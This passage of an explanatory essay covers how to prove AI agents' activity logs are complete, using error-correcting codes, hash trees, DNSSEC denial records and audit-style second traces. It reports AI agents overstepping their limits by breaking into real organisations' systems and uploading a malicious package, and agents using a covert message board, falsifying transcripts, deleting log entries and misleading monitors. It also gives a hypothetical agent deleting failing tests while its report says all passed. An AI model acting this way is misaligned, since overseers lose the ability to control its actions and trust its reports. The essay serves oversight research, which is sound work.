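Babai and colleagues' remedy is to increase the distance between records before anyone checks them. An error-correcting code turns each string into a longer one, called a codeword, so that the codewords of any two different strings differ in many positions. Engineers use such codes to recover data from scratched discs and noisy radio links.

Meir's *IP = PSPACE using Error-Correcting Codes* uses two very long tables to illustrate the benefit of encoding. One contains only zeros, and the other contains a single 1 and is otherwise all zeros. If a verifier could sample the tables' codewords instead of the tables themselves, it would only have to pick a random position and check whether the value there matched the codeword of the all-zero table.

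A code based on polynomials shows how this works. Take the four-entry record 0, 0, 1, 0, in which the third entry is an omission. Exactly one polynomial of degree at most 3 has these values at the points 1, 2, 3 and 4, with arithmetic modulo 101. The codeword also lists its values at 5, 6, 7 and 8:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean record | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
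| One omission | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 95 | 81 | 56 | 17 |

The records differ in one position out of four, but their codewords differ in five out of eight. The codewords of any two different records differ in at least five positions, because two different polynomials of degree at most 3 agree in at most three places.

For a record of a million numbers, the polynomial has degree at most 999,999, the codeword has 2,000,000 positions, and the prime must be larger than 2,000,000. Two different codewords agree in at most 999,999 positions, so they differ in more than half. A random comparison misses the difference less than half the time, and the probability that 20 comparisons all miss it is below

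> (1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576

Twenty queries therefore do what would take nearly a million queries on the unencoded record. The q/N limit does not apply because the omission now affects most positions of the codeword.

The managers cannot store the omission bits in this form in advance, because the bits depend on an account that nobody has written yet. They can instead encode the log itself, using several numbers for each entry. Suppose the author of the account later supplies a PCP of proximity for the claim that the stored codeword belongs to a record from which the account omits nothing important. If the account does omit something important, the stored codeword differs in more than half its positions from every codeword that would make the claim true. A verifier set to e = 10% must then reject the proof with high probability.

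Encoding the record also keeps the author from passing off a proof about an altered copy. Replacing entry 639,870 with a file listing produces a codeword that differs from the stored one in more than half its positions. Even if the proof is valid for the altered record, the verifier also queries the stored codeword and can detect the mismatch.

A fingerprint from the previous section is a single value of a similar code, at a point that the verifier chose in advance and kept secret. If the whole codeword is stored, the verifier can choose new positions for every question and has no secret to keep. But the codeword is twice as long as the log, and somebody has to store it. The proof is much longer than the codeword. For an importance test with a billion operations, the proof would probably have well over a billion positions, nearly all of which nobody would ever read.

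Babai and colleagues suggest that the prover could supply a program that computes any position of the proof on request. Such a program could adapt its answers to earlier questions. To prevent this, the verifier runs a second copy of the program separately, asks it one of the same questions, chosen at random, and rejects the proof if the answers differ. The verifier repeats this check several times.

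### Who encodes the record, and when

Babai and colleagues say their method lets "a single reliable PC" monitor "a herd of supercomputers" running unreliable software. If the claim reaches the checker already encoded, only the checker has to be trustworthy, and it is small enough to build with great care. The managers' log has to be encoded first, so whoever encodes it must be trustworthy too.

Encoding moves the work proportional to N from the verifier to the encoder, who has to process every entry but does so only once for all later accounts and questions. This work is much easier than checking coverage, because the encoder only does arithmetic and doesn't have to judge what is important. According to Babai and colleagues, suitable codes take only slightly more than N steps to compute.

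If the AI system that writes the account also encodes the log, it can replace entry 639,870 with a file listing before encoding it. The codeword will be valid and the proof will be correct for the altered log, so neither could reveal the change. The encoder should therefore be separate from the agents and from the author of the account. A small program on the logging server could do the encoding, provided that the agents have no access to that server.

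Once the codeword exists, small edits to it have little effect. To turn it into the codeword of a different record, an intruder would have to change more than a million of its two million positions. If up to 500,000 positions are wrong, the original is still the closest codeword, and a program can recover it. Babai and colleagues give a similar guarantee: if the verifier accepts a slightly damaged claim, the original claim is true.

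The code does not protect against someone who can replace the entire file. A company trying to hide the deletion could edit the log, encode it again and replace the old codeword with the new one. To prevent this, an outside party could keep the codeword, or the encoder could publish a commitment to it as soon as it is ready. The managers' 20 comparisons are useful only if the positions they read come from the encoder's original codeword.

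If the encoder waits until the end of the week, anyone with access to the log has up to seven days to edit it first. Encoding each hour's entries separately shortens this period to an hour, but an omission then affects only the codeword for its own hour. The managers would therefore need 20 comparisons in each of the week's 168 codewords, or 3,360 in total, which is still far fewer than a million. Shorter intervals leave less time for tampering but require more comparisons, and with a separate codeword for every entry, the managers would have to check all million entries.

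## Records arranged so that an absence can be proved

To confirm that a word is not in a printed dictionary, a reader looks at the two entries on either side of where it would be. The claim is about every entry, but because the entries are in alphabetical order, the reader needs to check only two. An untrusted party can prove an absence from a log in the same way if somebody has sorted the log and published a commitment to it, a short value that binds its maker to one version.

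### Hash trees

A common form of commitment is the hash tree, or Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. It uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns any data into a short value, called a hash, and for which nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same hash. The widely used function SHA-256 produces 32-byte hashes.

Suppose that the company's agents made four payments, to Adler, Brandt, Dorsey and Egan. A logging program hashes each payment to get H₁ to H₄, and then hashes the results in pairs:

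> H₁₂ = h(H₁, H₂), H₃₄ = h(H₃, H₄), root = h(H₁₂, H₃₄)

The managers keep only the root. To prove that payment 3 went to Dorsey, the prover sends them the payment and its path, the hashes H₄ and H₁₂. The managers hash the payment to get H₃, combine H₃ with H₄ to get H₃₄, combine H₁₂ with H₃₄, and compare the result with their root. An altered payment would give a different root unless the prover had found two inputs with the same hash. Doubling the number of payments adds one hash to the path, so for 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 payments a path has 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

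The root does the same job as the fingerprint that a verifier keeps for the sum-check protocol, but the managers can publish it and use it for any number of questions. Unlike the fingerprint's guarantee, the root's guarantee holds only against provers with limited computing power, because an unlimited prover could find two inputs with the same hash.

A path proves only that one particular payment is in the record. If the payments aren't stored in order, 40 valid paths do no more to prove the coverage claim than 40 ordinary look-ups.

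### Two neighbours and the gap between them

The four payments are in alphabetical order by recipient. To prove that no payment went to Cole, the prover sends the payments to Brandt and Dorsey with their paths. A path also fixes a payment's position, because the managers have to know at each step whether the supplied hash goes on the left or the right. A payment to Cole would have to come between these two payments, but the paths put them at positions 2 and 3, so there is no payment between them.

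With 2²⁰ payments, the proof is the two neighbouring payments and two paths of 20 hashes:

> 2 × 20 × 32 bytes = 1,280 bytes

The managers compute about 40 hashes instead of reading a million payments. The proof can often be shorter because the paths share their upper hashes. For half of all neighbouring pairs, 19 hashes are enough. Dummy entries at both ends of the list provide a neighbour for any name that would come first or last.

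The q/N limit doesn't apply here because the managers already hold the root, which depends on every payment.

Neighbouring entries can also prove that a list is complete. Suppose the prover claims that the agents tried to reach a particular outside server only three times. If the connection log is sorted by server address, the prover can send the three attempts along with the entries just before and after them. If these five entries are consecutive and the first and last have other addresses, there were exactly three attempts.

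### Signing the gaps between internet names

The domain name system (DNS) is the directory that computers use to turn a name such as www.example.org into a numerical address. Its security extensions, DNSSEC, let the owner of a group of names (a zone) sign the entries, so that a computer can check an answer from a server it does not trust. The servers often belong to someone other than the zone's owner. *NSEC5* (Goldberg, Naor and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of the University of Michigan, which had one of its name servers at the University of Wisconsin.

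A domain's owner can sign every existing name in advance, but it is harder to sign a statement that a name doesn't exist. Gieben and Mekking (2014), in *Authenticated Denial of Existence in the DNS*, explain why the obvious methods failed. If the owner signed one general denial, an attacker could copy it and send it in reply to a question about a name that does exist. There are far too many possible missing names to sign a denial for each in advance. Signing each denial on request was too slow for the hardware available before 2000, and every server would have needed the secret signing key.

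DNSSEC's designers chose to sign the gaps. The owner sorts the names and gives each one an NSEC ("next secure") record that contains the next name. Gieben and Mekking use a zone with three names, which needs three records:

| Name | Next name |
|---|---|
| example.org | a.example.org |
| a.example.org | d.example.org |
| d.example.org | example.org |

When a computer asks for b.example.org, the server returns the second record with its signature. The record shows that no name exists between a and d, so b does not exist. An attacker could send the same record in reply to a query for c.example.org, but this would do no harm, because c doesn't exist either.

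A zone can contain a wildcard, which supplies an answer for names that have no entry of their own. The absence of b therefore proves that b has no answer only if no wildcard covers it, and a denial may need a second NSEC record to show that none does.

### Keeping the other names secret

Every denial reveals two names that exist. An outsider who asks for b learns of a and d, can then ask for a name just after d, and can continue until they have listed the whole zone. Such a list is useful to spammers and to attackers looking for machines to break into. According to Goldberg and colleagues, some zones, such as .de and .uk, have to prevent this listing to comply with European data protection law.

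A later version, NSEC3, puts hashes of the names in order instead of the names. The outsider can still collect the hashes, guess likely names, hash the guesses and look for matches. Goldberg and colleagues cite a tool that tests up to about 17 billion guesses a day on an ordinary laptop. NSEC3 also lets large zones save space by leaving certain unsigned entries out of the chain. Gieben and Mekking note that the records then cannot prove whether those entries exist.

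Goldberg and colleagues proved that better hashing could not have solved the problem. If denials must be safe against dishonest servers and reveal no other names, the server has to perform a public-key operation, a relatively slow cryptographic computation, for each denial. This rules out any scheme that relies only on records the owner signed in advance.

NSEC5 adds a second key so that a server can prove a name is absent without letting outsiders list the names that exist. The server uses this key to compute a name's place in the order. Anyone can check the result, but nobody without the key can compute it for a guessed name. Someone who stole the key could list the names but could not forge a denial. According to the *NSEC5* project page, a later version handled 64,000 queries per second on a multi-core server.

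NSEC5 did not become a standard. Herzberg (2022), in *Question re prevention of enumeration with DNSSEC (NSEC3, etc.)*, a message to a network operators' mailing list, described the proposal as apparently dead. *Compact Denial of Existence in DNSSEC* (Huque, Elmerot and Gudmundsson, 2025) sets out a standard that instead uses signatures made on demand. The server needs only one record, in which it claims that the name exists but has no data of the requested kind. Goldberg and colleagues point out, about an earlier scheme of this type, that anyone who breaks into a server that signs with the zone's main key can use it to sign false denials.

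### Answers from a database that someone else runs

Companies that sell financial data often let other firms, called publishers, answer customers' queries. In *Authentic Data Publication over the Internet*, Devanbu, Gertz and colleagues describe a way for customers to check the answers without trusting the publisher. The data's owner builds a hash tree over the sorted records and gives customers the signed root. For a query such as "all trades between 10 and 11 o'clock", the publisher returns the matching records, the nearest record on each side of that range, and the hashes that connect them to the root. The size of the proof grows with the number of results plus the logarithm of the total number of records.

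*Overlay Indexes* (2019) suggests that such proofs take little time. It tested a related tree in an ordinary database program and reports an average of about 20 milliseconds to fetch a proof from a tree with 23 levels, and much less to check it.

The neighbouring records can be confidential. Pang, Jain and colleagues (2005), in *Verifying Completeness of Relational Query Results in Data Publishing*, describe a personnel officer who may see only salaries below $9,000. The officer's query returns $2,000, $3,500 and $8,010, but the proof that nothing was omitted also reveals the next salary, $12,100. Their own method shows that the next salary is above the limit without revealing it.

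Chen, Ma and colleagues (2008), in *Access Control Friendly Query Verification for Outsourced Data Publishing*, count records instead of relying on neighbours. Their example has the numbers 5, 10, 12, 16, 18, 20, 30 and 31. A user who may see only numbers from 10 to 28 asks for those from 15 to 24, and the publisher returns 16, 18 and 20. The owner has signed a statement that the permitted range contains five numbers. The publisher can show that nothing is missing by proving that at least two of those five lie outside the query, since at most three can then lie inside it and the user already has three.

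Chen and colleagues also require answers to be fresh, meaning they reflect the current database. A publisher could use Wednesday's signed root to prove correctly that no payment had gone to Cole, even if an agent paid Cole on Thursday. The managers therefore need to know they have the latest root.

Queries with two conditions require longer proofs or more storage. Suppose a customer wants everyone within a given salary range and a given age range. With one tree for each attribute, the publisher may have to list everyone in one of the ranges and prove that those missing from the answer fall outside the other. Devanbu and colleagues avoid this by attaching trees sorted by age to the nodes of the salary tree. For a million records, this takes very roughly 20 times as much storage.

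### The order is a claim about every entry

All these proofs assume that the tree's entries are in order, but whoever builds the tree can put them out of order. *Accountable Certificate Management using Undeniable Attestations* (2000) gives an example with four entries in the order 10, 40, 20, 30. The builder can prove that 20 is present by sending its path, and can also appear to prove that 20 is absent, because 10 and 40 are neighbours and 20 should lie between them. Both proofs match the same root.

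A dishonest builder could hide a payment to Cole by moving it to the end of the list, which may leave only one neighbouring pair out of order among a million. "The tree is sorted" is also a "for every" claim, so the q/N limit applies to anyone who tests it by sampling.

The same work proposes a partial remedy, a search tree in which every branching point contains a key that is included in its hash. To look for Cole, the managers compare the name with the key at the root, go left or right, and repeat. Since the name determines every turn, only one route is valid, and the builder can no longer prove both that Cole is present and that he is absent. Ostrovsky, Rackoff and Smith, in *Efficient Consistency Proofs for Generalized Queries on a Committed Database*, describe the general guarantee that nobody can find more than one database that fits the commitment, even if the owner cheated while making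 the commitment.

The builder must then give everyone the same answers, but those answers may describe the wrong database. If the builder left the payment to Cole out of the tree, or put it where no valid route leads, every proof of its absence will pass.

This matters less in DNSSEC, because the owner of a zone decides which names exist in it. A payment log is supposed to describe events that happened whether or not anyone listed them, so its managers need another reason to trust the tree. A small trusted program could build the tree as the payments occur, or an independent party with a copy of the log could sort the copy, rebuild the tree and compare the roots. Sorting and rebuilding is a one-time mechanical job, like encoding a record, and a computer could process a million payments in seconds. The builder could also use sum-check to prove the ordering.

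In *EVeCA* (2024), a system for querying blockchain data, an untrusted provider builds the tree. Because the provider's root is not reliable by itself, the system uses challenges to catch providers that have left data out. Its designers describe detection as highly likely, which is weaker than a guarantee for each entry.

### Public logs that independent readers check

A website proves its identity with a certificate, in which a certification authority confirms that a cryptographic key belongs to a domain name. If an authority issues a criminal a certificate for a bank's domain name, the criminal can impersonate the bank. The bank therefore wants to know that no such certificate exists, which is a claim about every certificate that any authority has issued.

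*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies a system in which certificates go into logs that anyone can inspect. The intention is that browsers will eventually refuse certificates that aren't in a log, which would force certificate authorities to submit every certificate they issue.

These logs are hash trees that store entries in order of arrival, and the operator may only add entries at the end. A short proof can show that a new version has kept all the old entries. For example, when a log grows from four entries to eight, the new root is the hash of the old root combined with one hash for the four new entries. That one hash is enough to show that the first four have not changed.

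Keeping a log in order of arrival makes it easy to detect changes to past entries, but it scatters the certificates for any one name throughout the log, so two neighbouring entries can't prove that the log has no certificate for the bank. Monitors, which are programs run by companies and volunteers, download all the entries and look for the names they watch. A monitor still has to read all N entries, but it can do so for thousands of domain owners at once, and an owner who doubts it can use another. The search is mechanical, and only the last step, deciding whether the bank asked for a certificate, requires knowledge that the bank has.

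An agent system could use both arrangements, with an append-only log to preserve the full record and sorted trees to answer particular questions about it. An independent reader would have to check that each tree contained all the relevant entries from the log.

### Questions that have a place in the order

Two neighbouring entries can prove that something is absent from the tree if all entries of that kind would lie together. For example, if the tree is sorted by recipient, two neighbours can prove that it contains no payments to Cole. They can't prove that nothing worrying happened, because worrying entries could be anywhere. If a logging program labelled each entry "worrying" or "harmless" and sorted by label, two neighbours could prove that no entry was labelled "worrying", but someone would still have to trust that the program had labelled a million entries correctly.

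The sort key therefore has to be fixed in advance, preferably before the agents begin work. A trusted party can sort an old log in a new way, but has to process all of it again. Devanbu and colleagues acknowledge that only queries with a tree built for them get short proofs. They consider this acceptable because most business programs ask the same few types of question. The managers of an AI system could likewise choose some questions before the week begins:

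| Entries | Sort key | What neighbours can prove | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | Recipient | No payment went to Cole | Whether a payment to a regular supplier was justified |
| Outgoing messages | Address | No message went to a given address | Whether a message to a permitted address contained customer data |
| Permissions used | Permission | No agent used its right to change passwords | Whether an agent used a permission for the wrong purpose |
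| Deleted files | Folder and file name | No agent deleted a file from the test folder | Whether an agent emptied a test file instead |

The last row would have exposed the omission in the payment example. If the logging program had written one line for each deleted file, the managers could have asked for all deletions in the test folder and received nine lines, plus the line on either side to prove that there was no tenth. They could then have searched the account for any mention of the nine. Checking the account's coverage of deletions would have taken 11 look-ups instead of a million.

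If the agent had emptied the nine files instead of deleting them, the same query would have returned no deletions, with a valid proof that there were none. The managers could guard against this by recording every edit as well as every deletion. But a query about the test folder would then also return all the ordinary edits the agents made to tests during the week, and the managers would have to read them to find the nine that mattered.

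## Whether the record holds everything that happened

Sorted trees, encodings, fingerprints and commitments protect entries only after somebody has recorded them, so they can't reveal an event that nobody recorded, such as a payment to Cole from an account that the logging program did not cover.

The claim that the record lacks nothing is another "for every" claim:

> For every event of the week: the record has an entry for it.

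Nobody can check that the record is complete by comparing it with a list of everything that happened, because the record was supposed to be that list. Suppose that in one week the agents did exactly what the record shows, and that in another they did the same things but also made one unrecorded payment. The two records are identical, so even a verifier that reads all 1,000,000 entries must reach the same verdict in both cases.

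### Anthropic's fourth incident

In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past test runs of its Claude models for cases in which a model had reached the internet. In these tests, a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three incidents. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it open, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

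Anthropic's July review reported three incidents and stated how many runs it covered, so its claim was accurate as worded, but a reader could have taken it to mean that there were only three. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published on September 9, 2026, adds a fourth. The July review used AI agents to search the transcripts, which are logs of what each model did and wrote, but it missed a separate set from runs that also had internet access. The fourth incident was not among the 141,006 transcripts reviewed, so reading them more carefully would not have revealed it.

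Anthropic's staff discovered the missing set in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. The fourth incident dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the model had made its intended target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise, but a flaw in the set-up kept it from stopping. It then gained administrator access to an outside system, collected more passwords and read personal information about one person.

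### What the scan of 481 million transcripts rests on

Anthropic next widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and, as Anthropic puts it, "no other cases of similar or worse severity".

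> 481 million − 9.2 million ≈ 472 million

About 98% of the transcripts therefore never reached the second stage, so for these the statement depends entirely on the first filter. The filter is sensible because an agent normally needs an address to break into an outside system, and that address normally appears in the transcript. But an agent could go through an internal server and leave only an internal address, or the part of the transcript with the address could be missing.

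For the other 9.2 million, the statement depends on Claude's ability to recognise an incident. A related test gives some reason for caution. Anthropic found that new monitors, which read a model's reasoning to detect reckless behaviour, would have missed the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public registry. The model wrote at the time that it was in a simulation, and its reasoning misled the monitors too. The large scan did find this incident, but Anthropic already knew about it.

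Finding all four known incidents is some evidence that the scan works. If its recall is r, and it finds or misses each incident independently, the chance of finding all four is r⁴. Setting this to 5% gives a lower bound:

> r⁴ = 0.05, so r ≈ 47%

A scan that misses slightly more than half of all incidents would still find all four about one time in 20. If its recall were 47%, finding four incidents would suggest that it had missed another four or five. The four incidents comprised seven test runs, and counting each run separately would raise the lower bound on recall from 47% to 65%. But four of those runs were attempts at the same exercise and attacked the same organisation, so a scan that catches one would probably catch the others. To reach a lower bound of 95%, the scan would have to find all of 59 independent incidents.

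The scan gives even less assurance than the 47% suggests, because the people who designed it already knew about the four incidents and would presumably have corrected any version that failed to find one. All four also came from exercises run by the same outside partner and involved the same kind of set-up mistake, so they are a poor guide to whether the scan would find an unfamiliar kind of incident.

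Randomly sampling the excluded transcripts would reveal little. If ten incidents were among the 472 million, a sample would need about 122 million transcripts for a 95% chance of including at least one. Researchers would learn more, with much less work, by planting invented incidents that differ from the known four and counting how many the scan catches.

The phrase "similar or worse severity" does not rule out milder cases, and the search covered Anthropic's own transcripts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions a further incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4. During the institute's own tests, Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the internet, this time with access that the testers had deliberately given it. The September assessment does not cover this incident. METR (2026) used narrower wording after scanning its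 own evaluations for agents that had hacked outsiders. It called the scan "initial" and wrote that it "currently" had no evidence of such cases.

### Reasons missing from a transcript

Anthropic also revised its conclusion about the models' motives. In July, it wrote that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation or an exercise, as their written reasoning suggested. By September, it thought it had relied too much on the models' own statements. A model does not always write down everything that influences its actions, so even an undamaged transcript can lack the real reason for an action.

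The researchers looked for evidence outside the original transcripts by restarting the models from chosen points and changing the information the models saw. When the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its stated belief that it was in a simulation therefore probably does not explain its behaviour.

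An internal research model stopped its attack once it recognised that the target was real, and the July post counted this in the model's favour. In most of the reruns, however, the model continued the attack. The original transcript was accurate, but it recorded only one of the ways the run could have gone.

METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period when the incidents occurred. METR's November 5 report on Anthropic is about how the company uses AI in its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the report is separate from the investigation.

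### Tracing 100 messages at OpenAI

METR had already investigated a larger incident at OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a storage area they could all reach and used it as a message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what they found and estimates how much of the agents' activity they could see.

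The investigators began with about 80 transcripts and soon had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. They also received a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. They could test the transcripts against the board by picking a random message and looking for the agent that had written it.

Of 100 random messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to their source. OpenAI searched more closely and traced six. It then checked about 300 messages about the attack, traced 25% of them, and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the agent activity. Most of the 285 transcripts were very long, often millions of tokens each, so nobody could have guessed from their size that about 70% of the activity was missing.

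OpenAI responded with 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. It chose these by a simple rule, taking the runs between July 7 and July 13 whose transcripts mentioned the board's location. With a total of about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators had AI agents trace 100 new random messages:

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the author and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
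| Found the likely author but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

METR concludes that the agents in this set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but the transcripts capture only "a bit over 90%" of it because many of them end early or have gaps. Some gaps arose when an agent's working environment reset to an earlier state, erasing the latest part of its transcript and memory. One agent saw messages under its own name and noted in its reasoning that it did not remember sending them.

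A sample of 100 leaves some uncertainty. Finding 93 actions is compatible with a true share of about 86% to 97%, and finding 99 authors with a share of about 95% to nearly 100%. METR separately estimates that only 3% to 4% of activity was lost through resets, which supports the higher figures.

The percentages describe only activity on the main message board, which is a bigger worry than sampling error. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board could not appear in a sample of messages. It would also be missing from the 1,196 transcripts, because OpenAI had selected them by searching for the board.

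The investigators therefore searched the transcripts for other channels and found several. Some agents had used other parts of the same storage system, including a message board about five hours older than the main one, and some had exchanged files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised messages within the storage system. METR has a similar impression but did not check the figure carefully. It believes that only a small minority of the messages went through channels outside the system, but it based this, too, on the transcripts it had.

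The terms of the investigation set other limits. OpenAI chose the period, June 26 to July 13. Agents had used similar boards during training since May, and they broke further into OpenAI's own systems after July 13, but the terms excluded both from METR's investigation. METR also did not look into whether the agents had used the board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face. The 90% figure is for one board in one week, so coverage of everything the agents did that summer could be much lower.

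### When agents can change the record

Many of the agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, and some tried to make the transcripts misleading. METR found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. These entries were all small tests that were easy to recognise. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the AI classifier used to search for them missed several cases that the investigators found in other ways.

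Skilful falsification of a transcript is difficult to rule out because the transcript would look normal. METR argues that agents would not have jumped from crude tests to undetectable changes, so if they had gone beyond crude tests, some moderately skilful attempts should have turned up. It found none. The argument is plausible, but it depends on METR recognising such attempts, and the search had already missed some simple ones. Agents also tried to delete log entries after the event. METR saw no attempt succeed but says it cannot rule out that one did.

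The message board provided a partial check. If an agent had falsified the transcript entry in which it posted a message, the entry would have contradicted the message on the board. But the agents could also reach the board. By July 19, they had administrator rights on the system that held it, and OpenAI did not copy the board's contents until July 20. METR considers it unlikely that the agents changed the board significantly, because they had little reason to and their known attempts failed. But METR could not confirm this, because it had no transcripts from the days when the agents had the most access. If OpenAI had copied the board on July 13, or published a cryptographic commitment to its contents then, later changes would not have mattered.

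### Correct and complete declarations

Nuclear inspectors had to change their methods because of a similar problem. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that nobody has diverted it to make bombs. A declaration is incorrect if it lists 100 kilograms of uranium in a store that holds 90. It is incomplete if it leaves out a second store. Inspectors can discover the shortage by weighing the uranium in the listed store, but nothing in the declaration leads them to the other one.

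Until 1991, nuclear inspectors mainly checked whether countries' declarations were correct. Iraq passed inspections of its declared material while it ran a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work took place in buildings Iraq had not declared for it at Tuwaitha, a research centre that inspectors visited regularly. More precise measurements of the declared uranium would not have exposed the programme. It came to light only after the Gulf War, when the United Nations Security Council required Iraq to admit inspectors to undeclared sites.

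The IAEA then began to look for evidence beyond the state's own declaration. Its inspectors wipe surfaces and analyse the dust for traces of undeclared work, and its analysts study satellite images. The Additional Protocol, a 1997 agreement that states can accept on top of the basic one, gives inspectors access to more places and requires states to report exports of certain nuclear equipment. If one state reports selling equipment and the buyer has declared nothing that would need it, the IAEA can ask what it is for.

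An early success came in North Korea in 1992. The government declared that it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990. Part of any such plutonium slowly decays into another element, americium, at a rate the government could not change. Separating the plutonium removes the americium, so the amount in a sample shows how long ago the separation happened. The IAEA's samples pointed to several different dates, which meant that North Korea had separated plutonium more than once.

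The samples did not show how much plutonium was missing from the declaration. To find out, the IAEA asked to inspect two sites it suspected of holding nuclear waste, but North Korea refused. Comparison with outside evidence can often prove that a record is incomplete without revealing what the missing part contains.

The IAEA's annual conclusions use different wording for different levels of evidence. For states where it has wider access and has finished a broad evaluation, it can conclude that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For states with only a basic agreement, it concludes that the declared material remained in peaceful use. AI companies could similarly distinguish conclusions about the transcripts they have reviewed from conclusions about everything their agents have done.

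### Debts that are not in the books

Financial auditors treat existence and completeness as separate questions. To test whether the debts in a company's books exist, an auditor can pick 50 of them and compare each with the supplier's invoice. This may expose a debt that the company invented or overstated, but it cannot expose one that the company left out, because the auditor picks only from debts in the books.

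To find missing debts, the auditor works in the opposite direction. Suppose the company's financial year ends on December 31. The auditor looks up what each payment on the January and February bank statements was for. If the company paid $80,000 in January for servers it rented in November, it owed that money on December 31, and the books for that date should include the debt. The method works because most suppliers want their money soon, so the payment for a debt that somebody kept out of the December books tends to appear in the bank's records a few weeks later.

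Auditors may also ask suppliers what the company owes them. They include suppliers to whom the books show no debt, because choosing only those with the largest recorded debts would tend to miss unrecorded ones. For sales, they can start from the warehouse's delivery notes and check that each delivery has an entry in the books. If the notes are numbered consecutively, a gap shows that one is missing.

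Each of these tests can miss a debt. A debt due in June may not lead to any payment in January or February, and a supplier who is helping the company hide a debt can give a false answer. The auditor also has to get statements and replies directly from the bank or the supplier, because a company that can falsify its books may also be able to forge a letter.

### A second trace for an agent log

Auditors, nuclear inspectors and METR's investigators all pick items from a second source of evidence about the same events and look for them in the record. Any item missing from the record is a gap. If every item is there, the record is probably reliable for the kinds of events the second source captures, but the check doesn't show whether the record omits other kinds.

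The managers of the payment software could arrange several such traces before the agents start work:

| Second trace | Who keeps it | What it could reveal | What could escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank statement | The bank | A payment without a log entry | A payment from an account the managers don't know about |
| Network records | The network provider | A connection to an outside server without a log entry | Messages between agents on the same machine |
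| Bill for the language model | The model's provider | Text that the agents generated but the log lacks | A false entry of the same length as the true one |
| Daily copies of the test folder | A separate backup service | Tests that an agent deleted or emptied | A test that an agent changed and restored between two copies |

The bill is perhaps the least obvious of these. If the provider charges for 3.10 billion tokens and the log contains 3.04 billion, the log is missing 60 million tokens of the agents' work. Like the North Korean samples, the bill would not reveal what the missing part contained, but it would give the managers a reason to keep looking. Daily copies of the test folder would have exposed the nine missing tests even if the agent had emptied the files, since each copy shows what the files contained that day.

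The agents should not have access to any of these traces. The message board at OpenAI was less reliable as evidence because the agents who wrote the transcripts could also access it. A bank, a network provider or a backup service under separate control is a safer source, as long as the agents don't have the passwords.

Somebody also has to compare the outside traces with the transcripts. The malicious package had left such a trace well before Anthropic reviewed its test runs in late July. PyPI's security systems had removed the package after about an hour, by which time it had run on 15 real systems. Until the review, Anthropic didn't know what had happened, and nobody had connected the package PyPI removed with the transcript in which a model described making it.

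## Deciding what is important, and how well AI reviewers notice what is missing

Even a complete log of the agents' actions doesn't determine which entries belong in a report of 40 claims. The proofs described so far rely on an importance test for that decision, preferably a mechanical one. But the managers need a test that picks out whatever would change their view of the week's work. Such a test is much harder to write down, so in practice a person or a language model has to judge each case.

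### Why a fixed test is hard to write

Any account much shorter than its record leaves things out. The managers' report has one claim for every 25,000 entries. A general sentence can cover thousands of entries, but only by dropping their details. "The agents tidied up the test folder" may be true, and in a sense it covers entry 639,870, in which an agent deleted nine tests. But it omits that the tests kept failing, which the managers need to know. An importance test therefore has to determine which entries and which details the account must keep.

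Importance also depends on what readers need to know, which can change after the report is finished. Suppose an agent installed version 2.3 of a common software library on Tuesday, and Friday's report left this out without anyone minding. If a researcher announces a week later that attackers can take over any system with version 2.3, the installation becomes the most urgent entry in the agent's log. A proof that the report met Friday's importance test would still be correct, but it would no longer show that the report included what readers need to know.

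Whether an omission is important also depends on what is in the report. The deletion matters largely because the report states to the managers that all 312 tests passed. If it had described the software as full of faults and not fit for release, nine more failures would have added little. A test of importance that considers the report's contents cannot run until the report exists, which rules out having a trusted program keep a fingerprint of the important entries for the sum-check protocol.

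### Entries that matter only together

On Monday, an agent copies part of the customer database into a temporary folder to test the payment software on realistic data. On Thursday, another agent gives an outside contractor access to the folder because the contractor needs a different file. Both steps are routine, and a reviewer who judges entries one at a time would pass over them. Together, the steps allow the contractor to read customer data.

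To rule out such cases, a reviewer has to consider every pair of entries:

> N(N − 1)/2 = 1,000,000 × 999,999 / 2 ≈ 5 × 10¹¹

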